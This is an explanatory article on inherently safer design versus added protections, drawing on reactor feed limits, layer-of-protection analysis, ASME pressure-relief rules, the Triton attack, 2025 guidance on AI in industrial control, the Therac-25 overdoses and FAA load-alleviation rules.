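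Inside the plant, too, reducing one hazard can increase another. Murphy and Ackroyd point out that a solvent with a lower boiling point can limit a runaway reaction, because boiling absorbs heat, but it gives off more flammable vapour. Hendershot gives the example of carbon dioxide, which can replace a flammable, toxic solvent, but only at high temperature and pressure.

The usual reply is that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, so engineers must compare alternatives one hazard at a time, including the hazards of transport. For the ammonia, they would weigh 18 tankers of the milder liquid against five of the more dangerous one. Sometimes a better design avoids the trade-off. One company built its new plant next to its ethylene oxide supplier and ran a pipeline between them, which removed both the storage tank and the deliveries. Another made toxic phosgene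 on demand instead of storing many tons of it.

*IST Trade-Offs* (2010), a conference paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, raises a more fundamental challenge. It argues that good safeguards can reduce the risk of a more hazardous option to that of the inherently safer one, or lower, though they require more money and oversight. That is often true. Kletz himself never wanted to ban large inventories, and asked only that designers make a small inventory "one of our aims". But the argument depends on the safeguards working for the life of the plant and not all failing together.

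### One reactor, four protections

Consider a stirred vessel that holds one reactant while a pump feeds in another, called A. Each kilogram of A releases 1,000 kJ as it reacts. Coolant at 20 °C flows through a jacket around the vessel and removes 5 kW for every degree by which the contents are warmer. If A reacts as soon as it enters, a feed of F kilograms per second brings the contents to

T = 20 + 1,000F/5 = 20 + 200F.

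The normal feed of 0.2 kg/s gives 60 °C. With the feed valve fully open, 0.6 kg/s flows and the formula gives 140 °C. Suppose a second, unwanted reaction begins above 100 °C and destroys the vessel. The feed must then stay below 0.4 kg/s.

An *orifice plate* can enforce that limit. It is a metal disc with a hole in it, which fitters bolt into the feed pipe. The flow through a hole of area a is about

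F = 0.6 × a × √(2ρΔp),

where ρ is the density of the liquid and Δp the pressure difference across the plate. For a liquid of 900 kg/m³ and a pump that can supply at most 5 bar, a 4.6 mm hole passes 0.3 kg/s, and the contents settle at 80 °C even if the software holds the valve wide open. *Limiting Reactive Feeds By Inherently Safe Design Methodology* sets out the same check for real plants. The engineer finds the safe temperature limit by screening the reactions, works out how much heat the vessel can lose and how much liquid the feed system can pass, and then confirms with an energy balance that the worst feed failure stays below the limit.

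The limit depends on the pump's pressure and the size of the hole. A replacement pump with twice the pressure would raise the flow by 41 per cent and the temperature to 105 °C. Wear that widened the hole to 5.3 mm would use up nearly all the margin. Kletz distinguished inherent safety from passive safety for this kind of reason. Fire insulation is passive and needs nobody to switch it on, but it can fall off, or maintenance workers can take it off and not put it back. By that standard, a feed pipe that is narrow along its whole length is better than a plate between two flanges.

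The plate also fails the worst-case command test if the software controls the coolant. If the contents absorb 6,000 kJ per degree of warming, a feed of 0.3 kg/s through the plate with the coolant off heats them by 3 degrees a minute, from 60 to 100 °C in about 13 minutes. Too much cooling is also dangerous. *Thermally safe operation of a cooled semi-batch reactor*, a study of slow reactions between two liquids, found that slight overcooling can let unreacted material build up and then overheat the vessel. Twenty minutes of feed through the plate without any reaction would leave 360 kg of A in the vessel, enough to heat the contents by 60 degrees. If it then reacted at 50 °C, too fast for the jacket to remove much of the heat, the temperature would reach 110 °C.

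A smaller feed tank deals with both sequences. If it holds only 200 kg of A, the reaction can add at most 33 degrees, so contents that start at 60 °C cannot pass 93 °C even without cooling. A batch needing 600 kg then takes three fillings, with time to cool between them, and the limit holds only if the software cannot refill the tank. Adding all 600 kg at once would release enough heat to raise the temperature by 100 degrees, and closing the feed valve could no longer help. In *Inherently Safer Processing*, Waldram and Singh therefore rate gradual feeding as inherently safer in principle than mixing everything at the start, most clearly when the feed rate controls the speed of the reaction.

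A *software limit* could hold the valve at the position that passes 0.3 kg/s. While the code works, the result is the same 80 °C, and engineers can raise the limit in minutes if they later fit a better jacket. But the valve can still pass 0.6 kg/s, and if an error opens it fully, the contents heat from 60 to 100 °C in about 14 minutes.

A *relief valve* can limit the temperature as well as the pressure. Suppose the solvent boils at 95 °C at the pressure that opens the valve. Boiling then holds the temperature below 100 °C for as long as the solvent lasts. With the feed valve fully open, the reaction produces 600 kW and the jacket removes 375 kW. The remaining 225 kW boils off 0.56 kg of solvent a second, since each kilogram takes 400 kJ to vaporize. If the coolant fails too, the relief valve has to pass 1.5 kg/s. Fitting the orifice plate halves that to 0.75 kg/s, so a design limit can reduce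 the size of the added protection that the vessel still needs.

Relief valves have two weaknesses here: they discharge flammable vapour, and they can open too late. At T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, a runaway reaction killed four people. Murphy and Ackroyd report that the vessel's rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts to relieve pressure, was set to burst at 400 psi, while the vessel was rated for 600 psig and normally ran at 50. In later tests, the pressure rose at about 2,200 bar a minute. At that rate it would go from 400 to 600 psi in under 0.4 seconds. The disc needed no software or power, but the runaway could no longer be stopped by the time the disc could open.

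An *automatic trip* acts earlier. A separate temperature sensor and logic unit close a second feed valve at, say, 85 °C. With the main valve fully open and the jacket working, the contents would take another six minutes to reach 100 °C, which is ample time for the second valve to close. But the trip cannot remove material that has already built up in the vessel, so it too would fail in the overcooling sequence.

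### Layer-of-protection arithmetic

Engineers compare such combinations with *layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA), which extends the calculation for the water tank's trip to several independent layers. In this illustration with round numbers, the initiating event, a software error that opens the feed valve fully, happens once in ten years and the trip fails on 1 demand in 200, the same rates as for the tank. The relief valve fails on 1 demand in 100, and fitters leave the plate out or install the wrong one in 1 annual overhaul in 1,000.

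| Protection | Probability of failure | Contents pass 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Software limit in the same controller | no credit | once in 10 years |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | once in 1,000 years |
| Trip | 0.005 | once in 2,000 years |
| Orifice plate | 0.001 | once in 10,000 years |
| Relief valve and trip | 0.00005 | once in 200,000 years |
| Orifice plate and trip | 0.000005 | once in 2 million years |

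The software limit gets no credit as a safeguard because the error that opens the valve may also disable the limit. Similarly, according to Henry's *Vessel Overpressure Protection Using System Design*, the American Petroleum Institute (API) standard for relief valves assumes that ordinary control valves are in manual mode or have already failed when the upset begins, so the designer cannot use them to justify a smaller relief valve.

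Companies set their own targets. Henry, an engineering consultant, says a typical requirement is once in 100,000 years for a catastrophic event and once in 1,000 years for a minor overpressure. The relief valve and trip together meet the stricter target, but neither meets it alone. The plate alone also falls short, because people can install it wrongly. The table does not show how often solvent vapour is released when the protections work. A vessel with only a relief valve releases vapour about once every ten years, when the valve opens as intended. Adding the trip reduces that to about once in 2,000 years.

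The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that on 1 demand in 1,000, sticky deposits have both blocked the relief valve's inlet and coated the trip's sensor. That fault alone would let the vessel overheat once in 10,000 years, twenty times as often as the table gives for the two layers together. A third or fourth layer would hardly help if the same deposits could disable it.

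The frequency of the initiating event matters just as much. Suppose a learned controller opened the valve fully every week. The trip would develop a fault about once a century, as on the water tank, and the vessel would soon depend on the relief valve alone, which fails 1 time in 100. Even if the staff repaired the trip as soon as they saw the relief valve lift, the vessel would overheat about once in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate. With the plate alone, it would overheat about once in 1,000 years, because a wrongly fitted plate would lead to overheating within days. All three together give once in 10 million years, but that figure is not credible, because some shared fault that the analysis left out would probably come first. Still, only the plate prevents the overheating without having to act each week.

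### Certification: omitting the relief valve

Pressure-vessel rules treat the two kinds of safety differently. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) normally requires a relief device on a pressure vessel. In 1996 it published conditions for omitting the device, and in 2008 it added them to its pressure-vessel code as paragraph UG-140. According to Inspectioneering's *ASME Pressure Vessels Without PRDs* (2023), most of the requirements are now in Part 13 of the code's Section XIII. Older documents and many engineers still use the name UG-140.

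The ASME provision formerly numbered UG-140(a) covers vessels in which the pressure is self-limiting. Henry's classic example is a vessel downstream of a centrifugal pump. If the outlet is blocked, the pressure rises only to the highest the pump can produce, and if that is below the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure (MAWP), the vessel needs no relief device for this event. A vessel can also be built to withstand the highest pressure a reaction can produce. Hendershot describes one built for 200 psig around a reaction that can produce at most 120 psig. He classed it as passive protection in 2004, and in 2012 wrote that people might disagree about the category but that it did not matter if the design was sound. Whatever the category, ASME requires the owner to show that no credible event can take the pressure above the MAWP.

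UG-140(b) covers vessels in which the pressure could keep rising unless instruments stop it, alone or together with a relief device. The analysis must show that no credible event takes the pressure above 116 per cent of the MAWP (11.6 bar for a vessel rated at 10 bar), after a correction for temperature. The owner must also identify the independent safeguards and analyse the reliability of the safety-critical instruments. API calls such a trip a *high-integrity protection system* and expects most of them to need SIL 2 or SIL 3. Process Improvement Institute's *Applying ASME Section VIII UG 140 Code Case 2211 1 Reasoning* (2026) also calls for SIL 2 or better. For the reliability calculations, API refers to IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic trips, which applies the SIL scale to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve.

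Both routes require an experienced team, including operating staff, to work through API's list of causes of overpressure and document the results. For a self-limiting vessel, the team then calculates the maximum pressure for each event and compares it with the MAWP. For a trip, the team has to estimate failure rates and set test intervals, which the plant must keep to for as long as it runs. As with the water heaters, a new controller can undermine the case for a trip, but the calculation for a self-limiting vessel still holds if the team assumed the worst commands the controller could give.

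The orifice plate would not qualify the example reactor for UG-140(a), because a loss of coolant would still overheat it. The small feed tank would prevent that overheating, but a fire outside the vessel could still boil the solvent whatever the controller did. The reactor would therefore probably keep its relief valve, sized for less vapour.

Henry insists that a trip should replace a relief valve only where the valve is impractical, for example because the fluid would plug it, and that owners should not use the rule to save money. Trips are usually more expensive once testing is included. *Overpressure protection pressure vessel system design through application ASME VIII UG 140* likewise calls the approach "deceptively simple and deceptively economical". This caution is reasonable because a trip that replaces a relief valve leaves electronics as the last barrier.

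### Triton and cyber-informed engineering

In 2017, intruders reached the programmable controllers that ran the automatic trips at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They installed malware, later named Triton, that could have altered or disabled the trips. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. Nobody was hurt, and the subsequent investigation uncovered the attack.

Until then, many engineers had assumed that running a trip on a separate computer was enough to make it independent of the control system. That is often reasonable for random faults. But both computers accepted new programs, so someone who could reach them over a network could change both. LOPA can't usefully estimate this risk. An intruder can open the feed valve and disable the trip on the same day, so it is no longer valid to multiply the frequency of the first event by the probability that the trip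 fails.

In the example reactor, such an intruder would still face the relief valve and the plate, neither of which accepts commands. On the earlier figures, the valve fails 1 time in 100 and the plate is wrong 1 time in 1,000. If the owner had used UG-140(b) to leave out the relief valve and had fitted no plate, the reactor would have no protection left against the intruder.

*Cyber-informed engineering* starts from this observation. Idaho National Laboratory developed the approach, and the US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. Engineers ask what the worst physical result would be if an intruder fully controlled the digital systems, then look for ways to change the equipment to make that result impossible or less severe. They might use a hole of fixed size, a mechanical relief valve or a trip wired from simple relays. This is similar to the worst-case command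 test, but the approach also accepts added protections if a network intruder cannot reprogram them. Plants still need passwords and network defences, which also have to protect them from theft and from costly shutdowns that hurt nobody.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published guidance that applies to AI in such plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers machine learning, large language models (LLMs) and AI agents. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make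 critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They also hold that humans remain ultimately responsible for functional safety.

The agencies do not rule out AI in control, and they note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models. They ask owners to voluntarily limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, set safe operating bounds, and keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that such plants require, and that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing.

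Most of these measures are added protections or procedures. The closest to a design limit is the advice to send data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in. An AI system that only receives data cannot open a valve, though it can still mislead an operator. However, the agencies also suggest that, as operators gain experience, safety thresholds in software can move from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection. An engineer can check a trip at 85 °C with a thermometer and a heat balance, but a trip whose threshold comes from a model of normal behaviour takes on some of the uncertainty it was meant to guard against.

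How much an operator can do depends on the process. The agencies caution that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the example reactor, an operator who got an alarm at 85 °C would have about six minutes to close the feed by hand. At T2 Laboratories, the vessel failed within seconds of reaching its relief pressure.

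## The Therac-25: software in place of hardware interlocks

Chemical companies usually keep an automatic trip separate from the control system, so that one error is less likely to disable both. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, had much less separation. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied on the control software for many of the checks that separate hardware had performed on an earlier model. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files. AECL refused to show users its source code, so the paper's account of the software faults rests largely on what AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

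### Two beams from one machine

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For shallow tumours, it accelerated electrons to energies of 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV) and sent them into the patient. For deeper ones, it fired 25 MeV electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays.

The raw beam was narrow and dangerous to tissue. In electron mode, scanning magnets swept it across the treatment area to spread the dose. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter called a flattener made the dose uniform, but it absorbed so much radiation that the machine needed an electron current about 100 times stronger than in electron mode.

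A turntable carried the equipment for both modes. One position put the scanning magnets and an ion chamber, which measures dose, into the beam's path. Another put the target, the flattener and a different ion chamber there. The third, called the field-light position, used a mirror and a lamp to show the operator where the beam would fall. It had no ion chamber because the beam was never supposed to be on in that position.

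A rough calculation shows how large a dose the Therac-25 could deliver if it ran at X-ray current with the wrong equipment in the beam. Suppose a patient is due to receive electrons at 200 rads a minute over a field of 170 square centimetres. (The rad is an old unit of absorbed dose, and a usual single treatment is about 200 rads.) The machine took 0.3 seconds to shut itself off after a fault, and in that time the patient should receive 1 rad. At X-ray current, the dose would be 100 rads. If the beam were also unscanned and fell on a spot 1 cm across, with an area about 200 times smaller than the field, the spot would receive about 20,000 rads.

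### What AECL left out

AECL had developed the Therac-20 with a French company, CGR, by adding a computer to a machine that already worked without one. The computer made the machine more convenient to use, but the Therac-20 kept its mechanical interlocks and the circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. The software moved the turntable and also checked its position by reading three microswitches.

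A protection is *independent* of the controller's software if nothing the software does, or fails to do, can keep it from acting. The Therac-25's microswitches were hardware, but they were not independent, because they only sent signals to the computer and had no effect if the program skipped the check. The Therac-20's circuits could keep the beam off without the software.

### The editing fault

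Two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, and came from the same sequence:

1. The operator types "x" for X-ray out of habit, accepts the other values by pressing return, and reaches the bottom line of the screen.
2. One routine looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts to set the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. The operator notices the mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" for electrons and returns to the bottom line, all within those 8 seconds.
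4. The routine misses the change. It looks for edits only while a certain flag is set, and it clears that flag after the first of several magnets.
5. Another routine, running at the same time, reads the new mode and turns the turntable to the electron position.

The screen then showed electron mode and the turntable was set for electrons, but the beam had the strength for X-rays. The software apparently had no check for this mismatch. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, had to practice before he could type fast enough to reproduce the fault, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him that the typing had to be fast.

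### The counter that returned to zero

The 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. During set-up, a routine ran several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 on each pass. A second routine checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. Class3 was one byte long and could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the check did not run. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment with the turntable still in the field-light position, the software would allow the full 25 MeV beam with no target and no scanning. AECL corrected this by giving Class3 a fixed non-zero value instead of adding to it.

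Both faults occurred only when an action fell within a narrow window of time. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, thought testing was unlikely to find every error of this kind, since the machines had run for thousands of hours without accident. He concluded that designers must try to prevent failures and also ensure that a failure does not have catastrophic results.

### The six overdoses

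The table follows Leveson and Turner. All the doses are uncertain, because the pulse rate at start-up differed between machines, and clinics that simulated the faults measured very different totals.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder | Not established |
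| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement | Probably software |
| December 1985, Yakima | No figure; much less than in 1987 | Skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability | Not established |
| March 1986, Tyler | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months | Editing fault |
| April 1986, Tyler | About 25,000, from AECL's later measurement | Brain injury; died after three weeks | Editing fault |
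| January 1987, Yakima | 8,000–10,000, against 86 prescribed | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer | Counter fault |

In several of these cases, the machine stopped itself but made it easy for the operator to continue. In March 1986 at Tyler, the overdose saturated the ion chambers, and the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The only explanation was "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the machine listed as "dose input 2". Leveson adds in *Medical Devices*, a later account, that AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The software classed the event as a pause, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

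Operators routinely pressed "P". A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator had been told in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault, because AECL had reused some of its routines in the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 used for teaching blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever new students arrived, then ran for months without trouble. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' "creative methods of editing" set off the fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, and no patient received an overdose.

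Accidents rarely allow a comparison this close to a controlled one. It covers only the editing fault, and the Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways, but the Therac-20's protective circuits directly explain the difference in outcome. The comparison also shows that good protection can hide a fault. The Therac-20's fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody traced the cause until people had died elsewhere. Engineers who judged the software by the Therac-20's injury record would have thought it sound.

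### AECL's safety analysis

In March 1983 AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of failures and assigns each a probability. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure. If the second figure was a rate per hour, one machine would select the wrong mode about once in 28,500 years, but the machine at Tyler made a similar error twice in three weeks.

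AECL assumed in its analysis that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the calculation. It also assumed that software does not wear out and that computer errors come from faulty components or from random disturbances such as alpha particles. The assumption about wear is true but irrelevant to systematic faults such as the two in the code. At best, the tiny numbers described how often correct software would go wrong on imperfect hardware.

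Testing could not have supported the figures either. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in those hours, the 3/n rule would support only a rate below about one dangerous failure per 900 hours. Supporting a claim of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 750 million hours without one, or about 85,000 years.

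AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton failure, suspected a microswitch, and changed how the computer read the switches. It then told hospitals that its hazard analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff suspected her heating pad, among other things. Their physicist later wrote that, given such a large improvement, they had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned.

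### The corrections

AECL's first remedy for the editing fault was a letter in April 1986 telling users to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and demanded a full plan. AECL revised the plan five times, finishing in July 1987. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA also had AECL recommend that clinics stop routine treatment, and the pause lasted until August 1987. The FDA's director of radiological products wrote that he was not convinced the software had no other dangerous faults, and the agency insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable.

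The most important addition was a single-pulse shutdown circuit. The beam arrives in pulses, and the old software cut it off only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit blocks the beam after one high pulse, whatever the software is doing. At 100 pulses a second, for example, 20,000 rads in 0.3 seconds is about 670 rads a pulse. That is still over three times a usual treatment, but far below 8,000 rads, which the physicist at Marietta thought was the smallest dose that could have caused his patient's injury.

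AECL also fitted a potentiometer, a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended one in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses. It might well have exposed the turntable's wrong position at Yakima in 1987. It would probably not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the correct position for the treatment shown on the screen but the current was wrong. A separate interlock linked the turntable to the bending magnet to ensure that the target and flattener were in place for X-rays. Before AECL made these changes, the Vancouver clinic had added its own gun-current interlock, which AECL called redundant.

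A later AECL safety analysis was more cautious about software. A consultant read the code that controlled scanning and energy selection. He found no path that would make it act wrongly, but the code was too complex for him to be confident, so AECL added interlocks independent of the computer for both functions.

### The design limit that treatment ruled out

The hardware interlocks missing from the Therac-25 were added protections, and restoring them did not build a safety limit into the design. The Therac-20 also fails the worst-case command test, because without its interlock circuits it could send the beam current used for X-rays through the electron position. Its advantage over the Therac-25 was that a software error could not disable those circuits.

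A beam too weak to injure anyone, whatever the turntable's position, would have been a safety limit built into the design, but it could not have treated patients, because radiotherapy works by destroying tissue. If the gun could supply only the current used in electron mode, a one-minute X-ray treatment would take an hour and 40 minutes. Even that weaker beam would deliver about 40,000 rads in a minute if left unscanned on a 1 cm spot.

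A hospital could have removed the danger of a mismatched mode by buying two machines, one for electrons with a weak gun and one for X-rays with the target and flattener fixed in the beam. If the X-ray machine could deliver at most 200 rads a minute, a runaway command would take 40 minutes to reach 8,000 rads, long enough for someone to notice. But the Therac-25 appealed to clinics partly because they needed only one machine.

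### Leveson's reassessment

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the current international standard for these accelerators, covers machines with computer-controlled settings and has a separate clause on protection against unwanted and excessive radiation. It applies to machines with maximum dose rates of up to 1 gray (100 rads) per second. The first Tyler patient received at least 16,500 rads in under a second.

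Nancy Leveson doubts that standards have dealt with the underlying problem. In her 30-year review, *The Therac-25* (2017), she found that engineers in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and weapons still often replace hardware backups with software, and that software often controls the backups that remain. Radiation overdoses had continued. She called the FDA's later follow-through weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them.

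She also pointed out that the Therac-25 was unusual because almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its specification asks but the specification is wrong. Better coding and testing against the specification would not catch such a flaw, but an independent limit on dose could, provided its designers did not work from the same mistaken specification.

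Her sharpest criticism was of probabilistic risk assessment. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used such an assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. She preferred the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify. The programme had lost no submarine in 54 years, whereas the Navy had previously lost one every three years on average. That record is impressive, but the programme changed much else too, so it cannot show how much the ban on probabilities contributed. Her objection is strongest against assigning a probability to an undiscovered fault, as AECL did, and has little force against failure rates for relays and valves.

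## Airliner strength and thrust reversers: design margin traded against system reliability

AECL let software take over from protective hardware without a sound estimate of how often the software would fail. US airliner rules also let software replace some structural strength, but they set conditions. If software reduces the loads on a wing, the manufacturer may build a weaker, lighter wing, but the less reliable the software is, the stronger the wing must be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, set these conditions in section 25.302 of its airworthiness code. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the rule, which took effect that September.

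### Limit load and ultimate load

Structural engineers start from the *limit load*, the greatest load they expect a part to meet in service, such as in the sharpest pull-up or strongest gust the code describes. They multiply it by a factor of safety, normally 1.5, to get the *ultimate load*, which the part must carry without breaking. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that preceded the rule, explains that the factor covers design uncertainties and loads greater than those expected in normal operation.

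Software can lower the limit load itself. In *load alleviation*, the flight computer moves the control surfaces to reduce the load on the structure. During a pull-up, for example, it can raise the outboard ailerons (hinged panels near the wingtips) to reduce lift where it bends the wing most. A rudder limiter protects the tail fin by reducing how far the rudder can turn as speed increases.

*Flight envelope protection* keeps the aircraft within a permitted range of speeds and manoeuvres. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2022) for the Falcon 6X, a Dassault business jet, describes a system that prevents the pilot from accidentally or deliberately exceeding a set speed. This system operates in the control system's normal mode. The jet also has load alleviation for manoeuvres and gusts.

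These functions are added protections, so when they stop working, the full load returns and the structure may not be strong enough to carry it. The old code did not require manufacturers to allow for the higher tail loads that follow a rudder limiter failure.

Newer control systems can also impose greater loads on an aircraft. The FAA's *Task 4*, a 1999 draft of the rule by a working group of regulators and manufacturers, points out that autopilots once had so little authority that pilots could readily counteract a failure. By 1999, some could manoeuvre an aircraft to its structural design limits. MCAS, a software function on the Boeing 737 MAX, later showed the danger of such authority when a sensor is wrong. Failures can also be harder to notice in newer systems, which can keep running in a degraded state that crews may not detect, whereas older ones tended either to work or to stop.

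### The three situations in 25.302

The rule covers any structure whose failure could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Engineers have to check that structure in three situations:

1. With the system working, they calculate the limit loads with its help and apply the usual factor of 1.5.
2. At the moment of failure, they start from straight and level flight, include a realistic correction by the pilot, and find the loads during and just after the failure. The factor lies between 1.25 and 1.5, depending on the probability P that the failure occurs in a given hour.
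3. For the rest of the flight, they recalculate the loads from the prescribed manoeuvres, gusts and landings with the system failed. The factor lies between 1.0 and 1.5, depending on the probability Q of being in the failed condition.

The two probabilities are linked by

Q = T × P,

where T is the average time in hours that the aircraft spends in the failed condition. The FAA gives the factors as two curves, each a straight line on a logarithmic scale between probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. As formulas, they are

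factor at the moment of failure = 1.5 + 0.0625 × (log₁₀P + 5),

factor for the rest of the flight = 1.5 + 0.125 × (log₁₀Q + 5).

Both factors stay at 1.5 when the probability is above 10⁻⁵. Below that, each tenfold reduction in probability lowers the factor for the rest of the flight by 0.125 and the other factor by 0.0625.

The working group reasoned that a wing breaks only if a system failure coincides with a load greater than the wing can carry. The less time the aircraft flies with the system failed, the less likely it is to meet a severe load in that time, so the wing needs less spare strength. The group wanted the probability of the two coinciding to be no greater than in aircraft with older control systems.

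Engineers may leave out a failure condition if it does not result from a single failure and they can show that it is *extremely improbable*. The FAA defines such a condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. Engineers customarily read this as a probability of less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, which is also where the curves end. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would accumulate 75 million hours, so a failure at that rate would have about a 7.5 per cent chance of happening once.

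The FAA applied the curves before the rule existed, starting in 1999, through *special conditions*, which it writes for individual models with features that the code does not cover. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) put the curves into Appendix K of CS-25, its code for large aircraft, in 2005.

### A wing with 25 per cent load relief

Suppose an alleviation system fails once in 100 million hours and the flight lasts another hour after the failure. P is then 10⁻⁸ per hour, and Q is 10⁻⁸. The factor is 1.31 at the moment of failure and 1.125 for the rest of the flight.

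Suppose also that the system cuts the wing's limit load from 100 units to 75, and that a failed system has no effect on the load. The wing must then hold 1.5 × 75 = 112.5 units with the system working and 1.125 × 100 = 112.5 units with it failed. A wing that holds 112.5 units therefore just meets both requirements, with a quarter less strength than the 150 units it would need without alleviation. The moment of failure doesn't require a stronger wing here, because the wing carries only about 40 units in level flight.

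The rule requires an indication to the crew whenever a failure leaves the structure with less than 1.25 times the strength needed for the prescribed loads. This failure leaves the wing with 1.125 times, so the crew must be told. The pilots can then slow down or avoid rough air.

For other amounts of relief, the two requirements are equal when Q = 10^(−5 − 12r), where r is the fraction of the load that the system removes.

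| Load removed | Strength the wing needs | Highest acceptable Q | Crew must be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | 1 in 1.6 million | No |
| 20% | 120 | 1 in 25 million | Yes |
| 25% | 112.5 | 1 in 100 million | Yes |
| 33% | 100 | 1 in 1 billion | Yes |

Detecting a failure matters as much as preventing it. If the same fault could go unnoticed between inspections 1,000 hours apart, the average time in the failed condition would be 500 hours. Q would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the factor to 1.46, so the wing would need 146 units, eliminating nearly all the saving. Manufacturers must therefore check for such faults and, as far as practicable, show them to the crew before take-off.

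During the 1999 consultation, one manufacturer of small jets said that Appendix K would make its aircraft heavier, while the FAA expected it to make aircraft lighter. In this example, the FAA is right if the system is reliable. If Q is above 10⁻⁵, the wing must be as strong as one without alleviation.

The FAA had doubts about the sliding scale. In 2022 it proposed a fixed factor of 1.5 at the moment of failure. For the rest of the flight, the factor would have been 1.0 if the crew knew of the failure, 1.25 if they did not but the failure was extremely remote, and 1.5 otherwise. The FAA explained that "probability estimates are not that precise". Nearly all the organisations that commented wanted the US rule to match the European one more closely. The FAA then accepted the sliding scale, adding that the special conditions had used the same curves and had proved safe enough.

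If the true value of Q is ten times the estimate, the wing in the example should have held 125 units instead of 112.5. An error of that size is easy to make with hardware failure rates, and the wing could still carry its full limit load. If the true value is a thousand times the estimate, the wing should have held 150 units, and the manufacturer has saved weight by making it too weak.

### Loads beyond the limit

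Load alleviation may not increase in proportion to the load. Suppose the ailerons reach the end of their travel after reducing the wing load by 25 units. A gust that would put 120 units on an unprotected wing then leaves 95, whereas a steady 25 per cent reduction would have left 90. The 112.5-unit wing would break in a gust 37.5 per cent beyond the limit, compared with 50 per cent for the plain 150-unit wing. The rule therefore requires engineers to investigate such effects somewhat beyond the limit conditions.

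Engineers may stop their analysis at the limit, however, if they can show that the aircraft has "design features that will not allow it to exceed those limit conditions". A mechanical stop that prevents the rudder from turning too far would be a design limit in the sense used here. But the rule does not restrict the phrase to physical features, so envelope protection in software could qualify too. Such software must still meet section 25.1309, the FAA's general rule on system reliability, which applies to any system on which compliance with the structural rules depends. Even so, engineers who add such a protection may not have to study what happens beyond the limit. The clause is most useful for manoeuvres, since no feature of an aircraft can keep a gust within limits.

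### Single failures

Engineers have to assess how any single failure would affect the structure, however improbable the failure is. Europe's rule requires them to assess only failures not shown to be extremely improbable, and does not mention single failures separately. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked the FAA to follow the European wording, while Boeing supported including single failures regardless of probability.

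The FAA kept the requirement, partly because it has long held that nobody can show a single failure to be extremely improbable. It also concluded that leaving single failures out would reduce safety. In the same document, it says it does not expect the differences between the two codes to lead to different levels of safety. That is consistent with its conclusion only if manufacturers in Europe assess single failures anyway.

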